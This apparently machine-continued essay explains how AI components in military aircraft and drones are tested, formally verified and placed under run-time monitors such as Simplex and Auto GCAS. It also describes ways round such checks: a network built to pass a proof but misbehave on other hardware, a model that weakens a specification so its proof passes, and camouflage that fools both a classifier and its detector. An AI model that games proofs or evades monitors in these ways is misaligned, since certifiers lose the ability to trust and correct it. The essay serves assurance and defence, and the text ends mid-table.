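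Testers can make a search that finds no counterexample more informative. They can measure its coverage, for example by the largest gap between tested conditions, although this becomes hard to calculate when many conditions vary. They can also plant known faults in a copy of the system and run the same search on it. If the search finds 19 of 20, it was a fairly severe test for faults of that kind.

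Pedrielli and colleagues' method, Part-X, divides the possible conditions into regions and fits a statistical model to the scores in each. It keeps dividing until it can classify a region as passing or failing, then estimates what share of the whole space fails and limits the probable error. The guarantee holds only if scores vary smoothly within regions and the statistical model suits them. The limit on the error also shrinks only roughly in proportion to the number of runs, so confirming a very small failure rate would take too many runs. The share of the space that fails can also differ from the probability of failure in use, because some conditions occur far more often than others. Engineers need a mathematical proof to rule out every counterexample in a defined set of conditions.

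### When the simulator is wrong

All these methods find failures in a simulated system. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked how well such failures carry over to a real system. They built a detailed digital copy of a test track in California and simulated a self-driving car turning right while a pedestrian hesitated in the road. The car had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian, measured between their centres. It failed to do so in about 2 per cent of 1,294 simulated tests. The team then recreated seven of the simulated cases on the track, in 23 runs with a real car and a dummy.

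| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 cases) | 8 | 5, including one collision | 3 |
| Safe (5 cases) | 15 | 1 | 14 |

Simulation was useful for choosing which cases to test on the track. Track tests were labour-intensive, taking eight people half a day to set up and another half day for about 25 runs. But three of the eight attempts to reproduce a simulated failure on the track did not produce one, so a team that trusted the simulator might have spent weeks fixing a problem that seldom occurs.

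The one unsafe run among the safe cases is more worrying. The simulated car had stayed 5.85 metres away, while the real one came within 1.94 metres. That case had scored better in simulation than one the team had classed as robustly safe, so a comfortable margin in simulation did not guarantee a safe run in reality. With only 15 runs, even if they were independent, one unsafe result would be compatible with a true unsafe rate as high as 28 per cent.

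Fremont and colleagues list possible causes, including GPS error, simplified physics, artificial sensor data and the hand-operated trigger for the dummy. They conclude that their simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car. The software dated from January 2019, and newer simulators may be more accurate, but each one needs a similar comparison.

For a military drone, some of that comparison may be impossible before a war. Testers can fly the drone near a friendly aircraft and cut its data link, but they can only guess how a jammer that the enemy has never switched on would behave. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) warns that operational conditions can deviate from field tests and undermine assurance arguments that rest on testing alone. Under the University of York's guide, developers must also specify and verify the assumptions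 behind a model of the environment. If the simulator doesn't include jamming, its results are not evidence about jamming, whether or not the search finds a failure.

### Recording doubts in the assurance case

A doubt of this kind belongs in the assurance case, next to the claim it threatens. Safety engineers call it a defeater, meaning anything that weakens or invalidates a claim. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone "can safely fly in current wind conditions", with the defeater "unless there is unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up". For the Nimrod, the missing defeater was "unless leaking fuel reaches a hot pipe".

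Engineers often record defeaters inconsistently or not at all, so later reviewers cannot tell why someone raised or dismissed one. From 46 papers, Gohar and colleagues derived 16 things that a record should contain. A shortened version for the drone's 500-metre claim might look like this:

| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Doubt | Unless jamming delays the data link by more than six seconds |
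| Source | Falsification search by the army's test team on software version 3.2 |
| Scope | Remotely controlled flights within range of enemy jammers |
| Rationale | Closest approach of 430 metres in simulation, repeated in a flight trial |
| Mitigation | The drone turns away by itself after three seconds without a signal |
| Residual risk | The turn could bring it near a different aircraft |
| Re-examine when | The radio changes, or intelligence reports a new jammer |
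| Status | Open; the programme's safety board decides |

The cards have had little testing. Gohar and colleagues applied them to two case studies and left user trials for future work. A card also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it, though an open entry with a named decision-maker is harder to overlook than a remark in a meeting.

Language models can help to find defeaters, which are doubts about a safety claim. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) calls such tools promising but says that they have limited coverage and rely on human judgement. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) reports that earlier work had used language models to write assurance cases and find defeaters, but not to review a finished case, and sets out to automate that review. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) addresses the quality of the defeaters. Quality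 matters because a model can produce hundreds of defeaters in minutes, and engineers sorting through them may miss the few that point to faults that could cause a crash.

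## Proving properties of neural networks

Unlike a search, a proof can rule out every failure of a stated kind, provided that someone can state it precisely. For a neural network, formal verification means proving that for every input in one set, the output stays inside another. If the network computes f, the claim is

f(x) ∈ Y for every x in X.

X might be every head-on approach by another aircraft within a certain distance, and Y might be every output that orders a turn. The methods below need the network's weights, as Levy and Perl point out, so a buyer with only black-box access has to rely on statistical tests.

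### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks are built from ReLUs, or rectified linear units. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

Suppose the specification requires that y never exceed 1.5.

Bound propagation computes the range of each node from the ranges of the nodes before it. Here a − b lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is correct but too loose to prove the claim. The sum could reach 2 only if both ReLUs equalled 1 at the same time, which is impossible because a and b cannot each be larger than the other.

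Branch-and-bound splits the problem into cases and recalculates the bounds for each. If a is at least b, the second ReLU is zero, and if a is less than b, the first is zero. In both cases, y is at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the specification holds.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Writing z for a − b gives

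y ≤ (z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1.

The two z terms cancel because the linear bounds, unlike simple ranges, preserve the fact that both ReLUs depend on the same quantity. The strongest verifiers combine such bounds with splitting.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false claim, and complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample. Range calculations alone are sound but incomplete, since they could not settle the limit of 1.5. Branch-and-bound on a ReLU network can be both sound and complete, because fixing every ReLU as on or off leaves only linear formulas. If the specification were y ≤ 0.9, the program would eventually find the counterexample a = 1, b = 0. But n ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

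### The ACAS Xu proofs

ACAS Xu is the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its developers first stored the best turn for each situation in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is large for a certified aircraft computer. They then explored replacing the table with neural networks that needed less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations could not rule out a wrong answer between the tested points.

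In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties on 45 prototype networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lost vertical separation. Each network had 300 ReLUs in six layers. The five inputs were the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. The five outputs were scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the advisory was the option with the lowest score.

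Because these inputs are physical quantities, engineers can write a specification in terms of them. Property 3 requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the drone at 960 feet per second or more, while the drone flies at 980 feet per second or more. The proof does not cover an intruder at 1,400 feet, which is outside the specified range.

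Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear constraints. It assigns separate variables to the input and output of each ReLU and lets their values be temporarily inconsistent. It then corrects the inconsistencies one by one, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after correcting it five times. Often, only about a tenth of the ReLUs had to be split.

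| Property | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved on 41, no answer on 4 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved on 1, false on 35 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved on all |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, flying the same way: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved on all |
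| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |

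Property 1 alone took more than four and a half days of computing. The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a real fault. The network disagreed with the lookup table, as it had in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain it.

Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks strongly tended to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder was far away. The counterexamples were useful here because they showed that the specification was poor. But a supplier could also dismiss an inconvenient counterexample by declaring the requirement too strict, so a certifier should ask who may change a specification after a failed proof, and on what grounds.

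The team also tested whether small changes to the inputs could alter the advisory. Around one input, Reluplex found a change of at most 0.05 (in the network's input units) that did so, and proved that none existed within 0.025. Around another, it took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 altered the advisory, but about four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1. A wider set of inputs usually means more cases to examine.

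### Why verification is hard in general

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Their argument turns a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or q or r". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can calculate whether a clause holds:

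clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r).

Each clause of the puzzle gives 1 if at least one of its three terms is true and 0 otherwise, with "not p" computed as 1 − p. The n clauses add up to n only if they all hold, so asking whether the network's output can reach n is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. Further ReLUs force the inputs to stay close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

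This result concerns the worst case, so a particular network may be easier to verify. Verifiers have also improved greatly since 2017.

### What verifiers could prove by 2026

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers 25 benchmarks and seven tools that stayed to the end. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 benchmarks and 13 tools. In both years a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points and a wrong result lost 150. The time limits within a benchmark could total at most six hours. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors, won both times.

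In the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94 per cent. That average includes 1,080 problems about one very small type of network, and results on other benchmarks varied widely:

| Benchmark | Weights per network | Average time limit | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
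| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem, including the five that Reluplex had failed to solve, and α,β-CROWN often needed only about two seconds. The VGG-16 result shows that formal verification can now work on networks of more than a few thousand neurons, which Levy and Perl call intractable, although some of the VGG-16 problems allowed changes to only a single pixel. The small transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, were harder to verify despite having about 2,000 times fewer weights. Difficulty therefore depends less on size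 than on the calculations inside the network and the range of inputs that the proof must cover. Even so, VGG-16's 138 million weights are far fewer than the billions in a large language model.

### When a verifier is wrong

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues count 955 wrong results from a tool called Agate, 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. These totals combine false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples. A bug in how Agate wrote out its counterexamples contributed to its total. For a certifier, a false proof is much worse than a bad counterexample, because anyone can expose a bad counterexample by running the network.

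False proofs are difficult to detect because the competition's organisers usually do not know the right answer. They penalise a reported proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the small vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems and received no penalty, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT's proofs may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed most of the problems with counterexamples and warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten wrong results elsewhere in the competition.

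To address this, some benchmarks have known answers or hidden counterexamples. The organisers eventually want to require a proof that a separate program can check, instead of accepting a tool's report that it found a proof. A certifier should ask for the same, or at least run two unrelated verifiers on every problem.

### Proofs that fail on real hardware

Most proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits, the same number as the Patriot's clock registers. With it,

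(16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216, but 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218.

In the first sum, the computer rounds away each 1 as it adds it. In the second, it adds the 1s together first, and their total is too large to be rounded away. Processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on different machines. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that such differences are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that existing verifiers produce. It also reports that ONNX, the file format used in the competition, omits implementation details that an exact proof would need.

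An attacker can exploit these differences. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes a network that behaves well in one computing environment and gives flipped labels for most inputs in another. In the sums above, subtracting 16,777,216 leaves 0 on one machine and 2 on the other, and a malicious supplier could use that difference to trigger the change in behaviour. A proof about the network in exact arithmetic would not reveal this. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would help only if the deployed system used the same arithmetic.

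Engineers can allow for ordinary rounding by proving a stricter limit than they need. If they prove that y is at most 1.4, and rounding on the actual processor can change y by no more than 0.01, then y stays below 1.5 in service. They have to establish the 0.01 figure for the processor, library and order of operations that the drone will use. If a network has enormous weights, like the ones needed for the switch, the possible rounding error may be too large for any useful margin, which would itself be a reason to reject the network.

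Reluplex used rounded arithmetic. Katz and colleagues checked the accumulated error at regular intervals and corrected it when it exceeded one in a million, but they acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. The competition has a similar difficulty. In 2026 the organisers re-ran every counterexample with one fixed version of the software, and did not penalise those that missed the required output by 0.0001 or less. They concede that results in borderline cases may still depend on the details of the calculation.

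For aviation, Cima and colleagues treat moving a neural network from the development computer to the aircraft as a separate step, with its own verification of accuracy, execution time and memory use. If an army compresses a classifier to fit a drone's processor, the weights change, so any earlier proof about them no longer applies.

### No formula for a civilian bus

For the drone classifier, writing the specification is a bigger obstacle to proof than the size of the network. An engineer can define "an intruder less than 1,800 feet away" with one inequality, but nobody can write "this is a civilian bus" as a condition on pixels. With such a condition, the army could label the pictures without a network.

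Proofs about image classifiers therefore usually start from a picture with a known label. The developers prove local robustness, meaning that no small change to the picture changes the network's answer. If xᵢ is the original value of pixel i, x′ᵢ its changed value and ε the largest change allowed, the claim is

if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then the label of x′ is the label of x.

In the vision-transformer benchmark, ε is 1/255, or one step on the usual brightness scale. Each picture has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and each value can stay the same or move one step up or down. One proof can therefore cover as many as 3³⁰⁷² pictures (a number with more than 1,400 digits), which would all look the same to a person.

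Some benchmarks describe changes that a camera would encounter. MetaRoom tests whether an indoor robot's classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 problems. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or a 4,000th of a degree of rotation, whereas a reconnaissance drone may move several metres between pictures.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but those networks tend to be less accurate. The 2026 report gives results for networks that sort pictures into ten everyday classes. "Certified accuracy" is the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness.

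| Change allowed per pixel value | Accuracy on unchanged pictures | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

These figures are for the narrower of two designs, and the wider one gave broadly similar results. If a drone classifier suffered a comparable loss, it would be better protected against faint, carefully calculated patterns but would make many more ordinary mistakes.

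Suppose the supplier proves robustness for 1,000 pictures of buses. The proofs cover those pictures and their near-copies, but not the next bus the drone photographs. They also do not cover mud, nets or a new camera angle, which change pixels by far more than ε. If the network already mislabels a bus as military, a proof of robustness shows only that small changes to the picture will not correct the mistake.

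One way to cover larger changes is to put a second network, called a generator, in front of the classifier. The generator turns a few numbers, such as the amount of slant, into a picture, and the verifier proves that the classifier gives the right label over a whole range of those numbers. In a 2026 benchmark of slanted handwritten digits, six tools solved all 72 problems. Such a proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so someone still has to show by testing that these resemble real ones.

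Verification is better suited to military networks whose inputs have a physical meaning. The aerospace company Collins supplied a benchmark of networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. Its engineers could specify, for example, that readings within given ranges must produce an estimate within an expected range. Seven tools solved all 62 problems. Engineers could write similar specifications for a network that combines radar tracks or controls an engine.

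### Proofs of a network inside its control loop

The ACAS Xu proofs concern one advisory at a time. Katz and colleagues did not prove that a drone following the advisories would avoid a collision, but suggested such a proof as later work. It would have to account for how each output moves the aircraft and so changes the network's next input.

Imagine an aircraft taxiing with its centre p metres from the centreline. A network estimates p from a camera picture, with an error e of at most 1 metre. Each second, the controller steers to remove half the estimated offset, so the next offset is

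p′ = p − ½(p + e) = ½p − ½e.

If p is between −5 and 5 metres, p′ is between −3 and 3, so the aircraft can never leave the 5-metre band. Engineers call such a band an invariant set. The calculation also shows that the aircraft would stay inside the band as long as the network's error was no more than 5 metres. To complete the proof, the engineers must establish a limit on the error for every picture the camera might take, which again requires the missing specification.

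TaxiNet, an experimental network that uses camera images to guide an aircraft along a taxiway, has become the standard test of this problem. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Sydney Katz and colleagues at Stanford put an image generator in front of the controller. The combined network took as inputs the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers representing variation in the surroundings. Because there were so few inputs, the team could trace whole sets of positions through the network and the equations of motion. They proved that the controller would keep the aircraft on the runway and steer it towards the centre for every image the generator could produce.

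In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and network with a table of how often the network had confused one position with another on a set of test pictures. A program could then calculate the probability of the aircraft leaving the taxiway, without a generator. The calculation is exact, but its starting figures are statistical estimates, so the result depends on whether the test pictures represent real use.

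The Stanford network also appears in the 2026 competition, where the task was to check whether its output stayed close to a simpler linear model that engineers could use in a closed-loop proof. Eight verifiers proved this in 59 of 60 cases and found a counterexample in the other. A ninth tool, SobolBox, gave the same answers, but its "proofs" rest on sampling and guarantee nothing. On another benchmark, SobolBox gave two wrong results.

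The competition also included closed-loop problems without cameras. One benchmark tests whether a controller keeps a small quadrotor drone stable. Two tools solved all 80 of its problems, proving stability in 68 and finding counterexamples in 12. In these problems, another small neural network, trained to approximate the physics, models the drone's motion. A proof of stability therefore applies to the approximation, and engineers need flight data to show that the real drone behaves closely enough like it.

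### HACMS and the proof of conventional software

Formal proof has already worked on military aircraft, though for conventional software. In 2012 DARPA began the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to build vehicles that hackers could not take over. Its test vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

Little Bird's new software used seL4, a kernel, the core program that controls what every other program on a computer may do. In 2009, a team at the Australian research centre NICTA had proved that the kernel's code matched its specification. Engineers used seL4 to divide the helicopter's computer into compartments with fixed channels between them. In 2015, DARPA gave professional hackers access to one compartment, but they could not break out of it or disrupt the flight.

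The engineers did not have to verify every program on board, because the kernel kept faults in sealed compartments away from the flight controls. An army could isolate the drone's image classifier in the same way, so that a crash in the classifier would not bring down the aircraft. But isolation would not protect the passengers of a mislabelled bus, because the design allows the classifier to send its labels to the analyst, including wrong ones.

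The specification was also easier to write than one for perception, because "a program in compartment A cannot change the memory of compartment B" has an exact meaning for a computer. The proof still depended on assumptions, including that the processor worked as documented.

### When AI writes the proofs

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Only a few very important programs could justify that much work. Language models have changed this by writing long proofs in the formal languages that proof checkers read. A proof checker is a fairly small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so the certifier must trust the checker but does not need to trust the language model or read its proof. The model can also try again after each rejection, which uses computing time instead of an expert's time.

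AI is also reducing the work needed to build verifiers. Two people built Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, by using the coding agent Claude Code for two months. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition and had no wrong results there. That is impressive test evidence but does not prove that Vibecheck is sound. If Vibecheck also produced proofs of its results for a separate program to check, a certifier could accept those results without examining how an AI had written Vibecheck's code.

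Proofs that take little time and labour could close some of the gaps described above. For the drone, an army could require a machine-checked proof that the program on board computes the network's output to within a stated rounding error. It could require another for the software that separates the classifier from the flight controls, and ask the supplier to renew both after every update. Renewing them for weekly updates would have been impossible when each proof took years.

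A proof checker does not check whether the specification is right, so it would have accepted a proof that the 737 MAX's flight-control software met its specification. AI adds another risk if the same model writes both the specification and the proof. In the two-ReLU example, a model that failed to prove y ≤ 1.5 could change the limit to 2 and submit a valid proof. The certifier should therefore fix the specification before the proof begins and have people who know the operation read every line of it. These readers could review statements about memory, distance and speed for a kernel or a collision-avoidance network, but for the drone classifier they would still have no statement of what makes a vehicle a civilian bus.

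## Run-time monitors around an unproved component

When engineers cannot prove that a neural network is safe, they may still be able to prove that a simpler program will override it in time. This program, a run-time monitor, checks what the system is about to do, so it works even if nobody understands the network. Suppose a second neural network steers the reconnaissance drone, which must never leave an approved area.

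### The Simplex design

A common arrangement, called Simplex, goes back to work at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It repeats four steps many times a second:

1. The unproved controller, here the steering network, proposes a command such as "full speed north".
2. The monitor predicts the position and speed that the drone would have at the next check if it obeyed.
3. The monitor calculates whether a simple fallback manoeuvre, started from there, would keep the drone inside the area. A small quadcopter could brake and hover.
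4. If so, a switch passes the network's command to the motors. If not, it passes the fallback's command.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) condenses this into one rule:

command sent = network's command, if the predicted next state is in S; fallback command, otherwise.

S is the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system within its limit from then on. It is smaller than the set of states within the limit now. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but no driver could stop it in time. The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback before the system leaves S.

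If the drone starts in S, the network can move it only to other states in S, and the fallback never takes it out of S. The drone therefore stays inside the area whatever the network does. The proof depends on accurate predictions and a working fallback but assumes nothing about the network, so the supplier can send a new version of the network every week without anyone repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues add that a monitor is no substitute for having some confidence in the main controller.

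### How early the switch must happen

If a drone flies at speed v, takes t seconds to start braking and then slows at a constant rate a, it needs a distance of

vt + v²/(2a).

A drone flying at 20 metres per second, with a half-second delay before it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, needs 10 + 50 = 60 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the drone travels 2 metres between checks. At 62 metres from the boundary, the monitor can let the network continue because the drone will still have 60 metres at the next check. At 61 metres, it must switch to braking, since waiting would leave only 59 metres and the drone would stop a metre outside the boundary.

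At 40 metres per second, the drone would need 220 metres to stop. If a tailwind cut the braking to 3 metres per second squared, the drone would need about 77 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and a monitor that switched at 60 metres would let it cross the line by about 17 metres. Engineers add a margin for such errors, but a larger margin makes the monitor interrupt the network more often when nothing is wrong.

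Engineers can work out S in advance for a simple vehicle. For a complex one, the monitor can instead simulate the fallback at every check, though longer predictions are more sensitive to sensor noise. The fallback must also end somewhere the vehicle can stay. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover, so it might fly to a safe area and keep circling there.

### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is a Simplex monitor in which the unproved controller is a human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

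The F-16 version continuously predicts the path this one recovery manoeuvre would follow and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. It takes control when the path, plus a buffer, touches the ground. To decide how late it should take control, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to dive at the ground and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that pilots would not consider a recovery a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. At 600 miles per hour, an aircraft covers about 1,300 feet in that time.

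The developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". One pilot had said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off.

Air Combat Command reports that tests up to 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the 3/n bound, 1,670 independent trials would support a failure rate of at most about one in 560. But each flight averaged about 16 recoveries, so the trials were hardly independent.

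The system's service record is better evidence that it is useful. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to hitting the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft between 2014 and July 2020.

Even this count involves judgement, because it depends on what would have happened without the software. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 saves, while the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts one. In one of the disputed cases, the software only sounded an alert and the pilot pulled up himself. Lockheed Martin also lacked the recorded data for its usual analysis.

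A monitor may not fail independently of the systems around it, as a crash in South Korea on 6 May 2023 showed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Electrical Issue, Poor Weather Led to Fiery F-16 Crash in S. Korea* (2024) reports that an F-16 partly lost electrical power 11 seconds after take-off. Within another 30 seconds, the navigation system and Auto GCAS had both failed. The pilot was in cloud with instruments that disagreed about where the horizon was, and he ejected at 710 feet. One fault had disabled both his instruments and the system meant to save him when he was disoriented.

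A separate power supply would have helped only partly. Auto GCAS must not act when a system that supplies its data has failed, because with false data it might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground.

### The X-62A flights

The US Air Force and DARPA used the X-62A, a modified F-16, to test machine-learned pilots. Safety pilots on board acted as the monitor for this unproved controller and could disconnect it. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights, which DefenseScoop (2024) dates from December 2022 to September 2023. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and went on to nose-to-nose dogfights against a crewed F-16, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The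 safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the dogfights.

The tests showed that a crew can fly experimental networks close to another aircraft without an accident, but they did not establish a low failure rate. Even if the crew had not intervened on any of the 21 flights, the 3/n bound would still allow a rate of necessary interventions as high as one flight in seven. The software also changed so much that the flights did not all test the same system.

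The published results also do not show how well the AI fights. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that officials declined to say how often it beat the human pilot. DARPA's programme manager said the purpose was to show that such software could be tested safely.

It is also unclear how much protection the safety pilots gave at the closest moments. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the aircraft were little more than a second apart. A person would struggle to notice a wrong turn and react in that time, but an automatic monitor could have made several checks.

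Later flights have moved closer to operational use. In June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab reported three flights in which Centaur, an AI pilot from the company Helsing, controlled a Gripen E fighter with a safety pilot on board. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, had entered weapons integration testing by February 2026, according to the Air Force Safety Center. These aircraft have nobody on board to disconnect the software, so they need a fallback that works automatically or over a radio link.

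### The ASTM F3269 practice

The standards body ASTM International published its first practice for run-time assurance, F3269, in 2017. It covered uncrewed aircraft with "complex functions", which developers cannot verify to the usual standard. The practice surrounds the complex function with a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions, so that developers can concentrate their verification on those simpler parts instead of fully proving the complex function. A 2021 edition covers aircraft more generally and allows designs other than a plain switch. One such design changes the command as little as necessary, so the drone would slow gradually near the boundary instead of braking suddenly.

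Hobbs and colleagues see this as a near-term path to certification, and it gives a certifier something definite to examine. An army could require the supplier to state each limit, formally verify the switching code, and show in flight tests that the fallback recovers from the edge of S.

An aircraft with several limits may be unable to respect all of them at once. For example, a drone about to hit a hill might be able to avoid it only by crossing the border of its approved area. NASA-linked researchers built a system that handles the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so it would avoid the hill and cross the border. A single monitor that considered both dangers together might find a better route, but would cost more and take longer to verify. If a neutral country lies across the border, commanders need to decide before the flight which limit takes priority.

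Hobbs and colleagues advise against adding a monitor where a simple controller would meet the requirements by itself. The extra parts can fail and give an attacker more targets.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The steering network suits a Simplex monitor because its limit concerns position and speed. The image classifier does not, because a monitor would have to recognise buses itself to detect a mislabelled one. Engineers instead use out-of-distribution detection to try to identify pictures unlike the training data, and send those pictures unlabelled to an analyst.

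The simplest detector flags any picture for which the network's highest score is low. This fails when the network gives a wrong answer a high score, as the Air Force's missile recogniser did.

Another method measures how far a new picture is from the training pictures. Before its last layer, a network reduces each picture to a list of numbers called features. If one feature averages 10 for buses, with a standard deviation of 2, a new picture with a value of 16 is three standard deviations from the bus average. The detector combines these distances across all the features, allowing for correlations between them, and flags a picture that is far from every class.

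Developers often score a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random unfamiliar picture a higher strangeness score than a random familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Developers may also set the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar pictures pass, and report what share of unfamiliar ones also pass.

These figures can make the detector look better than it is in use. Suppose the drone takes 10,000 pictures, of which 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. The analyst receives 80 correct warnings and 495 false ones, so only about one warning in seven is correct. The other 20 unfamiliar pictures get a label with no warning.

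The score also depends on which unfamiliar pictures the developers chose for the test. A detector that easily separates drone footage from pictures of cats may still fail to flag a new type of camouflage net as unfamiliar.

Detectors miss cases partly because training discards information that did not help with the original task. If the classifier learned to rely mainly on the road surface, a strange vehicle on an ordinary road produces ordinary features. Models that estimate how probable a whole picture is can rate unfamiliar pictures too highly. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained such models on photographs of animals and vehicles, and the models rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than the photographs.

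The classifier can still mislabel a familiar picture, such as one of soldiers travelling in a civilian bus. An enemy who has a copy of the system can also search for camouflage that fools the classifier without triggering the detector. The detector can help catch a failed camera or unexpected snowfall, but it cannot provide the guarantee that Simplex gives for position and speed.

### Which weapon limits a monitor can enforce

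Now suppose the army arms the drone. Short, readable code could block the release of a weapon unless four conditions hold:

| Limit | What the code checks before release | What could make the check wrong |
|---|---|---|
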